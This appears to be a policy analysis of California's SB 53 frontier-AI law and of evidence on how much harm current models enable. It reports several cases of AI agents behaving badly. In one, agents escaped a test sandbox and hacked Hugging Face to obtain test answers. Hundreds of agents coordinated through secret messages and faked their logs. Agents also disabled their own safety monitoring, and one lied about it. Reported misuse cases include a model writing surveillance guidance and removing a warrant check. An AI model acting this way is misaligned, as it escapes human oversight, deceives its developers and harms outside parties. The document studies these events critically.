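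Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*, examines a requirement much closer to a safety framework. Fourteen states had passed laws requiring manufacturing plants to study their use of toxic chemicals and write a plan for reducing pollution. Each plant decided what to put in its plan and generally didn't have to carry it out. Bennear used data on about 31,000 plants to compare changes in pollution where the laws applied with changes elsewhere. Plants under the laws cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% relative to the others and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source. The effect seems to have faded after about six years.

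This was not a randomised experiment. A state that passes a planning law may also hire keener regulators around the same time, or have voters who have started to complain about the local factory, and either could reduce pollution on its own. The plants also reported their own releases. Still, the result counts strongly against the view that a plan written by the company itself must be worthless.

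Even a plan that nobody has to follow can reduce pollution, probably because writing it reveals waste that nobody had looked for. A manager who has to trace where a solvent goes may find that the plant is buying chemicals and then throwing them away. AI developers may have similar oversights, such as a test environment whose outside connections nobody has reviewed, and writing a framework might lead somebody to review them.

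But using less solvent saves the plant money, while a filter against bioweapons mostly costs the developer money. The plant can also check next year's figures to see whether its plan worked, but a developer has no such figure for catastrophes, so a bad plan can go unnoticed for years. Bennear's result is therefore a reason to expect some benefit from SB 53 where danger comes from neglect, but a much weaker one where the company already knows about the danger and would have to give something up to reduce it.

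### Two complaints about OpenAI's promises

SB 53 had been in effect for less than six weeks when a watchdog first accused a company of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was the first model to be rated "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal system for classifying dangerous capabilities. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

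OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked such autonomy. The company conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive measure of long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that a company with an unclear rule should clarify it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

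An outsider can't easily settle the dispute, but it shows how loose wording protects a company that writes its own rules. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

In May OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI commits to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each kind, with separate safeguards for each tier. The company presented the document as an explanation of how its existing practices fit SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and described the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. The new document is probably the clearest product of the laws so far, but it is uncertain whether they changed what anyone at OpenAI did.

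In its second complaint, in September, the Midas Project said OpenAI had not used the new tiers. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had published none for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had evaluated the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra's cyber ability "critical", the highest level. But the Midas Project pointed out that the framework has no assessment for loss of control.

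This complaint looks stronger than the first because it doesn't depend on an ambiguous phrase. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its own plan. If it assigned them privately, SB 53 would still seem to require a public summary of the results, at least for the kinds of risk that could lead to a catastrophe. (The plan may include harmful manipulation only to meet EU requirements.) OpenAI might answer that its other evaluations are equivalent to assigning tiers, but that is harder to argue for loss of control.

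If a court agreed with the Midas Project and counted every missing tier as a separate violation, four kinds of risk across three releases would make twelve violations. The maximum penalty would be $12 million, which OpenAI could easily pay. It may matter more that a small nonprofit could compare a company's promises with its published reports and find a gap. It could have done the same before SB 53, but it could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a promise, not the law.

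### The Hugging Face hack

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block such work so that it could measure their full ability, and it kept the agents in an isolated environment. They got out, reached the internet and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they apparently did so because they had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

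The scale became clear only later. Pho reports in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that around 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack. They also faked parts of their activity logs.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and disclosed it on July 16 without naming a culprit. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. It is not entirely clear when OpenAI first knew, which matters because SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it. OpenAI (2026) wrote in July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. California's Attorney General later wrote in a lawsuit that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both could be true if staff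 noticed the activity but didn't recognise what it was.

OpenAI's first account left out a lot, and people in the industry called for more information. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report and gave access to two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which published their own findings in late August.

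The researchers' access was limited to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. At the company's request, they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. These are some of the first things a government investigator would want to know. But SB 53 gave nobody a right to such access, so the researchers had to accept OpenAI's terms.

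OpenAI later fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Duball describes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. One of them confirmed that they had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. Whether or not they had, SB 53's whistleblower section protects employees who go to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and METR is neither.

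### Did OpenAI have to report it?

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether it did. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, by the lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026), concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the hack.

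Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the hack caused none of these. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer, applies only if several conditions are all met.

The first is deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked logs and secret messages found later make this much easier to establish. Snow answered before METR and Redwood published, so he may not have known about this evidence either.

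The second condition is that the deception happened outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". This condition is probably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks, not to find out whether the models would deceive the company and attack a stranger. KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

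The remaining requirement is that the incident demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, since the hack caused little financial loss and fell far short of mass death or a billion dollars in damage. But SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and hundreds of agents carried one out, unprompted, against a real company. If officials had thought this very unlikely before July, they should have raised their estimate of the risk afterwards, which seems to be what "demonstrates" means. A court might still find the increase too small to be material.

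So the state's reading is more likely to be correct, but it is an agency's view of a difficult clause, not a ruling. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so the same doubt will apply to their laws when they take effect.

The gap did little harm here. OpenAI disclosed the incident five days after Hugging Face did, and a mandatory report would have contained little more than a date and a short summary. The gap matters more when the victim does not notice an incident or does not know who caused it.

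### How the other incidents came to light

Several such incidents emerged in the following months. According to Mission Local, Reuters revealed in early September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. An OpenAI agent also got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not learn of this until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

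Duball reports that by the end of September OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations whose security its models had bypassed, or whose websites and services the models had disrupted or otherwise harmed. By mid-October it had also published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026).

| Event | How others learned of it | What brought it out |
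|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face hack, July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack, then OpenAI identified its models | Detection by the victim, then company choice |
| German website, May | Reuters reported it in September | The press |
| Medicare portal, June | The Australian government learned of it in September | Probably a company notice, amid heavy publicity |
| 19 published cases, mostly May and June | OpenAI published them by mid-October | Company choice, after publicity |
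| More than 80 losses of control in testing | OpenAI told California's Attorney General | A state investigation |

No event in the table is known to have become public through an SB 53 incident report, but companies may still have filed some. They send the reports through a confidential channel at Cal OES, California's emergency office, and the public can't request copies. Even when the office shares a report with the legislature or the federal government, it must strongly consider trade secrets and security, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the law has gone unused or has been working out of public view.

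Two cases that OpenAI described in October are the most likely to have required a mandatory report. According to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026), agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. That is close to the law's fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The company said the behaviour might be harmless persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation. It is not known whether OpenAI also reported the cases to the state.

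The delay is more troubling than the secrecy. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, and its agents were getting into other people's systems in May and June. If the law had required a report within 15 days of any loss of control, even one that hurt nobody, and OpenAI had recognised these events as losses of control, officials would have heard about some of them before the July hack. They might then have asked what the company was doing about its test environment. SB 53 would have given them no power to make the company stop, but a company that has just reported a fault to the state has a strong reason to fix it.

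Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, though the incidents had not triggered any disclosure rule. KQED noted in July that the lack of disclosures from Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers did not mean nothing had happened there. If a company suffers publicly for being open, as OpenAI has, others may conclude it is safer to say nothing. A reporting duty with a low threshold would reduce the disadvantage of being open because it would apply to every company.

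### What OpenAI changed, and what it asked for

After the hack, OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems, accepting that this would slow its research. It also shut down the unreleased prototype that had taken part in the attack. By late August it had concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security, Fortune (2026) reports.

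These are the best-documented changes of this kind in SB 53's first year, and at least some of them probably lowered the risk. But the law probably doesn't deserve much of the credit. The company had just accidentally attacked a stranger in front of the whole industry, and the level that Astra reached comes from the Preparedness Framework, which predates SB 53. The law may have made that framework a little harder to ignore, since a large developer can now be fined for breaking its own plan. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the possibility of a fine affected its decisions, and there is no similar developer not subject to the law to compare it with.

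On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. According to Constantin, OpenAI was the first major developer to call for changes to the law. It wanted SB 53 to cover models that are still being trained or evaluated, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

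By requesting the amendment, OpenAI admitted that the law as written did not cover the problem. The request is also rather narrow, because it defines a serious incident as conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls and compromise the outsider's confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face hack and probably the Medicare breach. It would not clearly cover an agent that knocks a website offline without reading anything private, or one that takes over OpenAI's own systems. By August OpenAI was already making many of these improvements, so the amendment would have required relatively little extra work from it while binding its competitors. That is a reason for legislators to write the definition themselves, though it does not make the amendment a bad one.

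### The lawsuit rests on older laws

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI after the hack, subpoenaed the company around the start of October, and sued it in mid-November. His office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

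The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither of which is SB 53. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code is the state's general law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance. Both are much older than frontier AI. Bonta could have brought a case under them if the legislature had never passed SB 53, so the lawsuit is not evidence that SB 53 works.

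A breach of SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because California courts allow a plaintiff to use section 17200 against a practice that another statute makes unlawful. Bonta's central allegations are that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 forbids large developers to do either where catastrophic risk is concerned. If a court found OpenAI liable because it broke its published framework, SB 53 would be partly responsible for the result.

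The older laws may be more useful to Bonta. Under SB 53 he can seek only fines, while in a nuisance case a judge can order the defendant to end the danger, which could mean changing how OpenAI tests its models. The nuisance claim also avoids the argument over whether the hack was a critical safety incident. Bonta does not have to prove that anyone was close to a catastrophe, only that OpenAI's testing endangers the public in a way that counts as a nuisance. That is a fairly novel use of nuisance law, and OpenAI will presumably contest it.

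Much of the complaint is about what OpenAI has disclosed. Bonta writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and of answering his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI had published 19 cases a month earlier. Even if all 19 were among the 80 that Bonta cites, the public would have known about fewer than a quarter of them.

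SB 53's supporters wanted it to produce this kind of evidence. But more than ten months after the law took effect, the state was using subpoenas and a lawsuit to find out how often one San Francisco company had lost control of its models.

### Europe has had less time

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

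It is too early to conclude much from the European record, because four months is very little time for a contested case to get from a first request for documents to a fine. The Hugging Face hack and most of OpenAI's published cases also date from before August. The next incident of this kind will be a better test, because the Code of Practice covers more kinds of incident than SB 53 does, and the Commission can follow up a report with an investigation. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act also allows confidential information to be shared with other countries, so American officials might eventually learn about a Californian company's incidents from European officials.

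Europe's rules also make it harder to judge the effect of SB 53. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for both the European and California rules, so there is no way to know whether the company would have written one for California alone.

### Somewhat safer, or aimed at the wrong events?

Andrew Doris's judgement that SB 53 may have made Californians "somewhat safer" is plausible. The law led OpenAI to commit publicly to rating its models for loss of control, which gave the Midas Project a commitment to hold the company to. The law also gave some employees a protected way to warn the state. Bennear's findings on plants suggest that merely having to write a plan can lead people to find problems. Newsom himself said that the law "does a little, not enough".

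Yet there is no public example of any of these benefits, such as a developer delaying a release because of SB 53, or an official learning of a danger from a mandatory report and getting somebody to fix it. Mission Local reports that Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

The critics can point to actual events. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, says that the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face hack. Calvin argues that SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits, which SB 53 dropped, and would have required companies to take further measures against losses of control. Wiener has an obvious interest in his own bill, and nobody can check what it would have done. An auditor might have missed the fault that let the agents out, as OpenAI's own staff did. Still, the inspections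 that Levine and his colleagues studied give some reason to think that outside checks do more than plans companies write for themselves.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That defence is reasonable, because no one died in any of these events, and a law meant to prevent catastrophes has not failed just because it does not cover smaller incidents. If OpenAI had to report each of its 80 losses of control in full, officials might spend their time reading about trivial ones.

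This defence works for a law meant to punish catastrophes, but less well for one meant to warn of them. As Arnold and Llerena argue, if companies have to report only disasters that kill people or cause enormous damage, the state will learn little that it couldn't have read in the news. The events officials could learn from in time are escapes that hurt nobody, and SB 53 mostly leaves these out. The critics therefore have the stronger argument on incident reporting. Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong, but he now supports amending it.

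It is still unclear whether the rest of the law works, partly because so much of it operates in private. The public can't find out whether OpenAI's confidential summaries to the emergency office in the spring mentioned agents getting out of their test environments. If they did, the state received a warning because of the law but took no visible action. If they didn't, the company either had not assessed the danger or had not thought it worth mentioning.

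## How much serious harm can people already do with today's models?

Hackers already use commercial models to steal from large organisations, and security services use them to watch citizens and exiles. It is much less clear how much of this they could have done without AI, because hardly anyone has measured it. In biology, researchers have run a randomised trial, but it tested models that are now well over a year old, and there is no known biological attack in which AI helped.

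The argument that today's models enable serious harm has four steps:

1. Models on sale will help with harmful tasks.
2. Some people use them for such tasks.
3. The help adds to what those people could have done anyway.
4. The added harm is serious.

Reports of AI crime usually show that a criminal used a model and that somebody got hurt, but they don't measure uplift, the additional harm the model made possible. If a gang breaks into 14 companies with a model's help and would have broken into 10 without it, the uplift is four companies, even though the police will record 14 break-ins.

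Uplift also depends on what the gang would have used instead. If it can switch to another model that is nearly as good as Claude, Claude may add very little to its crimes even if AI adds a great deal. Anthropic found a platform for virologists that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude was likely to refuse them. So a company may prevent very little harm by stopping its own model from helping.

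### Do the models help, and do people ask?

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation.

Claude stopped some of this by refusing requests, but not all of it. It refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian hacker, but was less reliable when the purpose was harder to see. In China, a user with links to the police asked for a report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but when the user tried again, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets.

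These are Anthropic's most notable cases, and they cover only Claude. Anthropic also has an interest in looking vigilant. But outsiders have confirmed parts of its account. Microsoft had already published a report on one of the hacking methods, and journalists had described one of the surveillance vendors in 2023.

Only one case of misuse, which was distillation, involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The company attributes this partly to their safeguards. Timing probably matters too, since Fable went on general sale only in June 2026, and ordinary criminals had no access to a model of that class for most of the period. The cases therefore mostly document the harm that people can do with a company's second-best models.

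### Hacking has become cheaper

In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude to carry out cyberattacks on European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist broke into at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records, including some that listed people's political opinions, from a platform for running political campaigns. They then combined stolen data from many sources into a site where anyone could look up supporters of a political movement by name.

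Criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, worked on a larger scale. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The same person collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The criminals also gained access to an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

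This is serious harm by most standards, even though nobody died. It is harder to establish how much the models contributed. ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before it used AI agents, and Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on a technique entirely new to defenders. Anthropic's expert judgement that lone operators now do the work of skilled teams is plausible, but nobody has compared these hackers with similar ones who had no model.

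The main change seems to be in the cost of attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that robbing a small company brings in $3,000 on average but takes $10,000 worth of skilled labour, so it isn't worth doing. If a model cuts the labour to $1,000, robbing that company and thousands like it becomes profitable. The added harm then comes from attacks on companies that criminals would previously have left alone, and each attack may look ordinary.

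Official statistics would probably miss much of this harm. The FBI recorded about $32 million in ransomware losses in 2025, but that figure normally leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs, and some victims report no loss.

#### What 832 banned accounts show

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, a broader sample than the case studies. It matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

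Most of the users wanted help preparing an attack. About 67% used the model to work on malware, while only 6.5% used it to move between machines in a network they had already entered. Moving between machines is a better sign of danger because it means someone is using the model in a live break-in.

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The increase doesn't measure growth in harm, because the score adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Someone who builds working malware and never uses it still gets points for intent and for the model's help. Guru and colleagues chose this design so that Anthropic would notice such people early, and they say the scores don't predict whether an attack will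 succeed.

The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample could also have shifted, because it includes only accounts whose activity the company knew in enough detail. For the same reason, the study can't show that the number of AI-assisted hackers is growing, although they list this among their findings.

According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The gap would likely be much wider if people had to master each technique themselves, so the model is probably supplying knowledge that less skilled users lack. But a beginner can ask for code that covers 16 techniques without getting any of them to work against a real target. Every user in the sample also had Claude, so there is no comparison group without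 AI.

#### How good are the best models at hacking?

Tests of the models give firmer numbers, but they measure ability rather than harm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted in April. The review treats finding a weakness in software and writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the weakness) as separate skills, both of which an attacker needs.

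The evidence on exploits is strong. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The rise in recorded software vulnerabilities is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is much better than older models at finding them. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so the organisations were searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl,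 a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability. Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter than in finding more flaws.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview completed the attack on one simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had ever completed it. Quinn reports on the technology site Digit that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

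That uncertainty is about a model from April, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger ones since. OpenAI rated the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra "critical" in September. Today's best models may not share the April model's limits. The tests don't show how much of this ability a criminal can use by getting around the safeguards on a commercial model.

### Surveillance, propaganda and weapons

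Anthropic's surveillance cases come closer to measuring uplift, because one describes the same organisation before and after it adopted an AI assistant. A Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious groups once consisted of many teams of analysts. Anthropic says a single office now does the work, using the assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and members of a Taiwanese church. Anthropic does not say how many investigations the old teams produced, so the size of the gain is unknown, but the saving in labour must be large.

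Another operator, also apparently working for Chinese state security, tried to recruit informants against Uyghurs in Syria. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude wrote the messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in. A government could have hired a translator, but translators cost money and can leak information.

The surveillance platform in Mali is probably the most serious case. The subscriber who built it had Claude remove a step that would have required a warrant before the system compiled a file on a phone number. Human rights groups and the US State Department have documented the detention and abduction of opposition figures by Mali's security services. No public evidence shows that the platform led to any particular arrest, and Mali might have bought something similar anyway, since private companies have long sold surveillance products. Even without an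 identified victim, though, a system that covers 25 million SIM cards in such a country is serious harm.

An influence campaign can use a model heavily and still do very little damage, because the model makes articles almost free to produce but doesn't supply an audience. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, and hardly anyone seems to have read them. Most of the other propaganda that Anthropic found also reached few people, except where state radio or television carried it.

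Conventional weapons are harder to judge. Like the group in Yemen, a small team of Russian freelancers used Claude in place of software engineers. They were building a swarm of attack drones designed to choose targets, including people, without human approval. They tested the code in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards. Such groups already had the hardware and some expertise, so the model saved them programming work rather than giving them a weapon they knew nothing about. There is no evidence that the drones have flown in combat.

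### How much fraud does AI cause?

Victims reported $20.877 billion in losses from all internet crime to the FBI for 2025, in just over a million complaints. Those related to AI made up 2.2% of the complaints and $893 million, or 4.3%, of the losses.

The average loss in an AI-related complaint was nearly $40,000, compared with $20,699 for all complaints. This difference may only reflect the type of scam, so it doesn't show that AI doubles what a scammer can steal. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams. Those scams cause unusually large losses whether or not they involve AI, with an average of about $118,000.

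The FBI suggested in iTnews that its AI figures may be too low. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and a well-written message from a chatbot looks like one from a person. But the loss figure could also overstate the losses that AI caused, because it includes the whole loss in each complaint, even if the scam would have worked without AI. It may also include scams that used AI only as a sales pitch, such as a fake fund that promised to pick shares with AI.

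The yearly totals don't isolate AI's effect either. Reported losses grew by 26% in 2025, but FBI figures show they had grown by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was released. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme Frontline, attributes the rise to both AI and cryptocurrency without separating their effects. Complaints involving cryptocurrency account for more than half of all the losses.

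#### Correcting for unreported scams

Most victims never report scams to the authorities, so surveys give a better idea of total losses. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), based on a representative survey of 5,173 American adults, estimates that scams cost individuals at least $68 billion in 2025. About 6% of adults lost money to a scam, and only 13% of victims told federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency.

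The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tried to correct the FBI's figure for AI-related fraud losses for underreporting. An older survey had found that about 14% of fraud victims contacted federal authorities, so the group multiplied the reported $893 million by 7.1 to get $6.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026).

This estimate is probably too high. The method assumes that victims who don't report lose as much on average as those who do, but someone who has lost only $100 is less likely to report it. Gallup's figures support this. At most 13% of victims had reported to the FTC, but the losses reported there came to about $16 billion, or 24% of Gallup's total. By that comparison, the multiplier for money should be closer to four than seven. Multiplying also can't correct the AI label, since the result still depends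 on which victims noticed AI and still counts losses that would have happened anyway. Surveying more victims wouldn't fix these problems either.

The Chinese dating apps described earlier show roughly how much labour AI can replace. Anthropic found that Claude had sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. A person writing one message a minute for eight hours every day would send 6,720 in that time, so the operators would have needed about 350 people to do the same. They still hired people for video calls, which Claude could not make.

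Scammers had cheap labour before AI. The FBI says organised criminals in Southeast Asia run cryptocurrency investment scams largely with the forced labour of trafficked people. If AI only replaces some of those workers, the number of people scammed may not change much, but if it lets a small team run scams that once took a guarded compound of workers, there will be more scammers.

Even a modest effect would be serious. If AI raised scam losses by 5%, it would account for about $3.2 billion of Gallup's total, yet the increase would not be noticeable in figures that often move by 20% or more from year to year. So AI may well already cause more financial harm through fraud than the FBI's figure implies, but it is just as possible that it causes less.

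### Can a novice make a pathogen with a model's help?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports one of the few controlled tests of uplift, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some had help from mid-2025 AI models and others did not. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

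Randomising who gets a model matters because people who choose to use one may also be more motivated or more able. Testing them in a laboratory matters too, because a model can score highly on written biology questions and still be of little use to someone who has never handled living cells.

The result is good evidence against a dramatic effect, such as models turning most novices into competent technicians, but a trial of this size can easily miss a smaller one. Suppose 10% of people would succeed without a model and 20% with one. A trial with 153 people, split equally between the two groups, would fail to find a significant difference about six times out of ten. Yet such a doubling would matter a great deal if it applied to people trying to make a weapon.

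The trial also can't show what current models do. Its result fits Anthropic's assessment of its 2025 models, but the company does not apply that assessment to its current ones. Whether a stronger model would help novices more depends on why they failed. Better advice might not help much if they were clumsy with the equipment, but a model that is better at diagnosing problems could help a lot if the advice was wrong or they couldn't tell what had gone wrong.

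The trial also didn't test experts, and all five of Anthropic's biology cases involve experts. They need no help with basic laboratory work, but a model may save them weeks on planning, analysis and writing. In two of the cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and Anthropic's filters let most of the work through. Anthropic allowed this deliberately, because the filters are mainly meant to keep novices away from known weapons and the same toxin research can lead to painkillers.

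Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity connected with hostile states' institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A few could have served either medicine or weapons. From the outside, the company often can't tell which purpose the work serves, and some of the scientists may not know either. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers who believed their work was basic or defensive.

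#### How developers rate their current models

Developers have to decide how to treat a model before anyone can run a long trial with it, so they set thresholds and apply stronger safeguards when a model may have crossed one. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help with known weapons, and *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats Opus 5.5 as having reached it. The higher one concerns new weapons, and in November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. That judgement also applies to Fable 5.2, which is the same model with different safeguards.

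The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with the decision but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. A rating is also a precaution rather than a measurement of uplift.

### Where the evidence is strong

| Kind of harm | Is serious misuse documented? | Has anyone measured uplift? | What is still inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
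| Hacking | Yes, with many victims | Only the models' ability in tests | How many attacks would not have happened without AI |
| Surveillance | Yes, including a national system | No, but one unit did its work with far fewer people | How many people suffered because of it |
| Fraud | Yes, with large losses | No | AI's share of the losses |
| Biology | Research that could be misused, but no attack | Yes, for novices with mid-2025 models, with no significant effect | What experts or novices could do with present models |

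The evidence therefore supports the claim that present models already enable serious misuse in hacking and surveillance, if "enable" means making it cheaper and faster. The stronger claim, that the harm could not have happened without AI, is most believable for people working alone, like the French-speaking activist, and least believable for governments that could have hired more staff. AI is certainly involved in fraud, but its effect on the total amount is a guess. In biology, a null result from mid-2025 is somewhat reassuring, but only about the models available then.

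## Why might everyday misuse weigh more with a firm than a catastrophe?

A firm that cares only about money will prevent a harm if the harm would cost it more than preventing it would. A catastrophe could do far more damage than any firm can pay for, so the firm has too little reason to guard against one. This is a strong argument that firms will do less about catastrophes than the public would want, but a much weaker one that they will put everyday misuse first, because people outside the firm bear most of the harm from misuse too.

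### Costs that fall on strangers

A paint factory pays for pigment and labour, so the price of its paint covers them. The price doesn't cover the harm to people downwind who cough because of the factory's fumes. Economists call this harm an externality, a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people who take no part in it. Since the factory doesn't pay for the harm, it makes too much paint and buys too few filters for its chimney.

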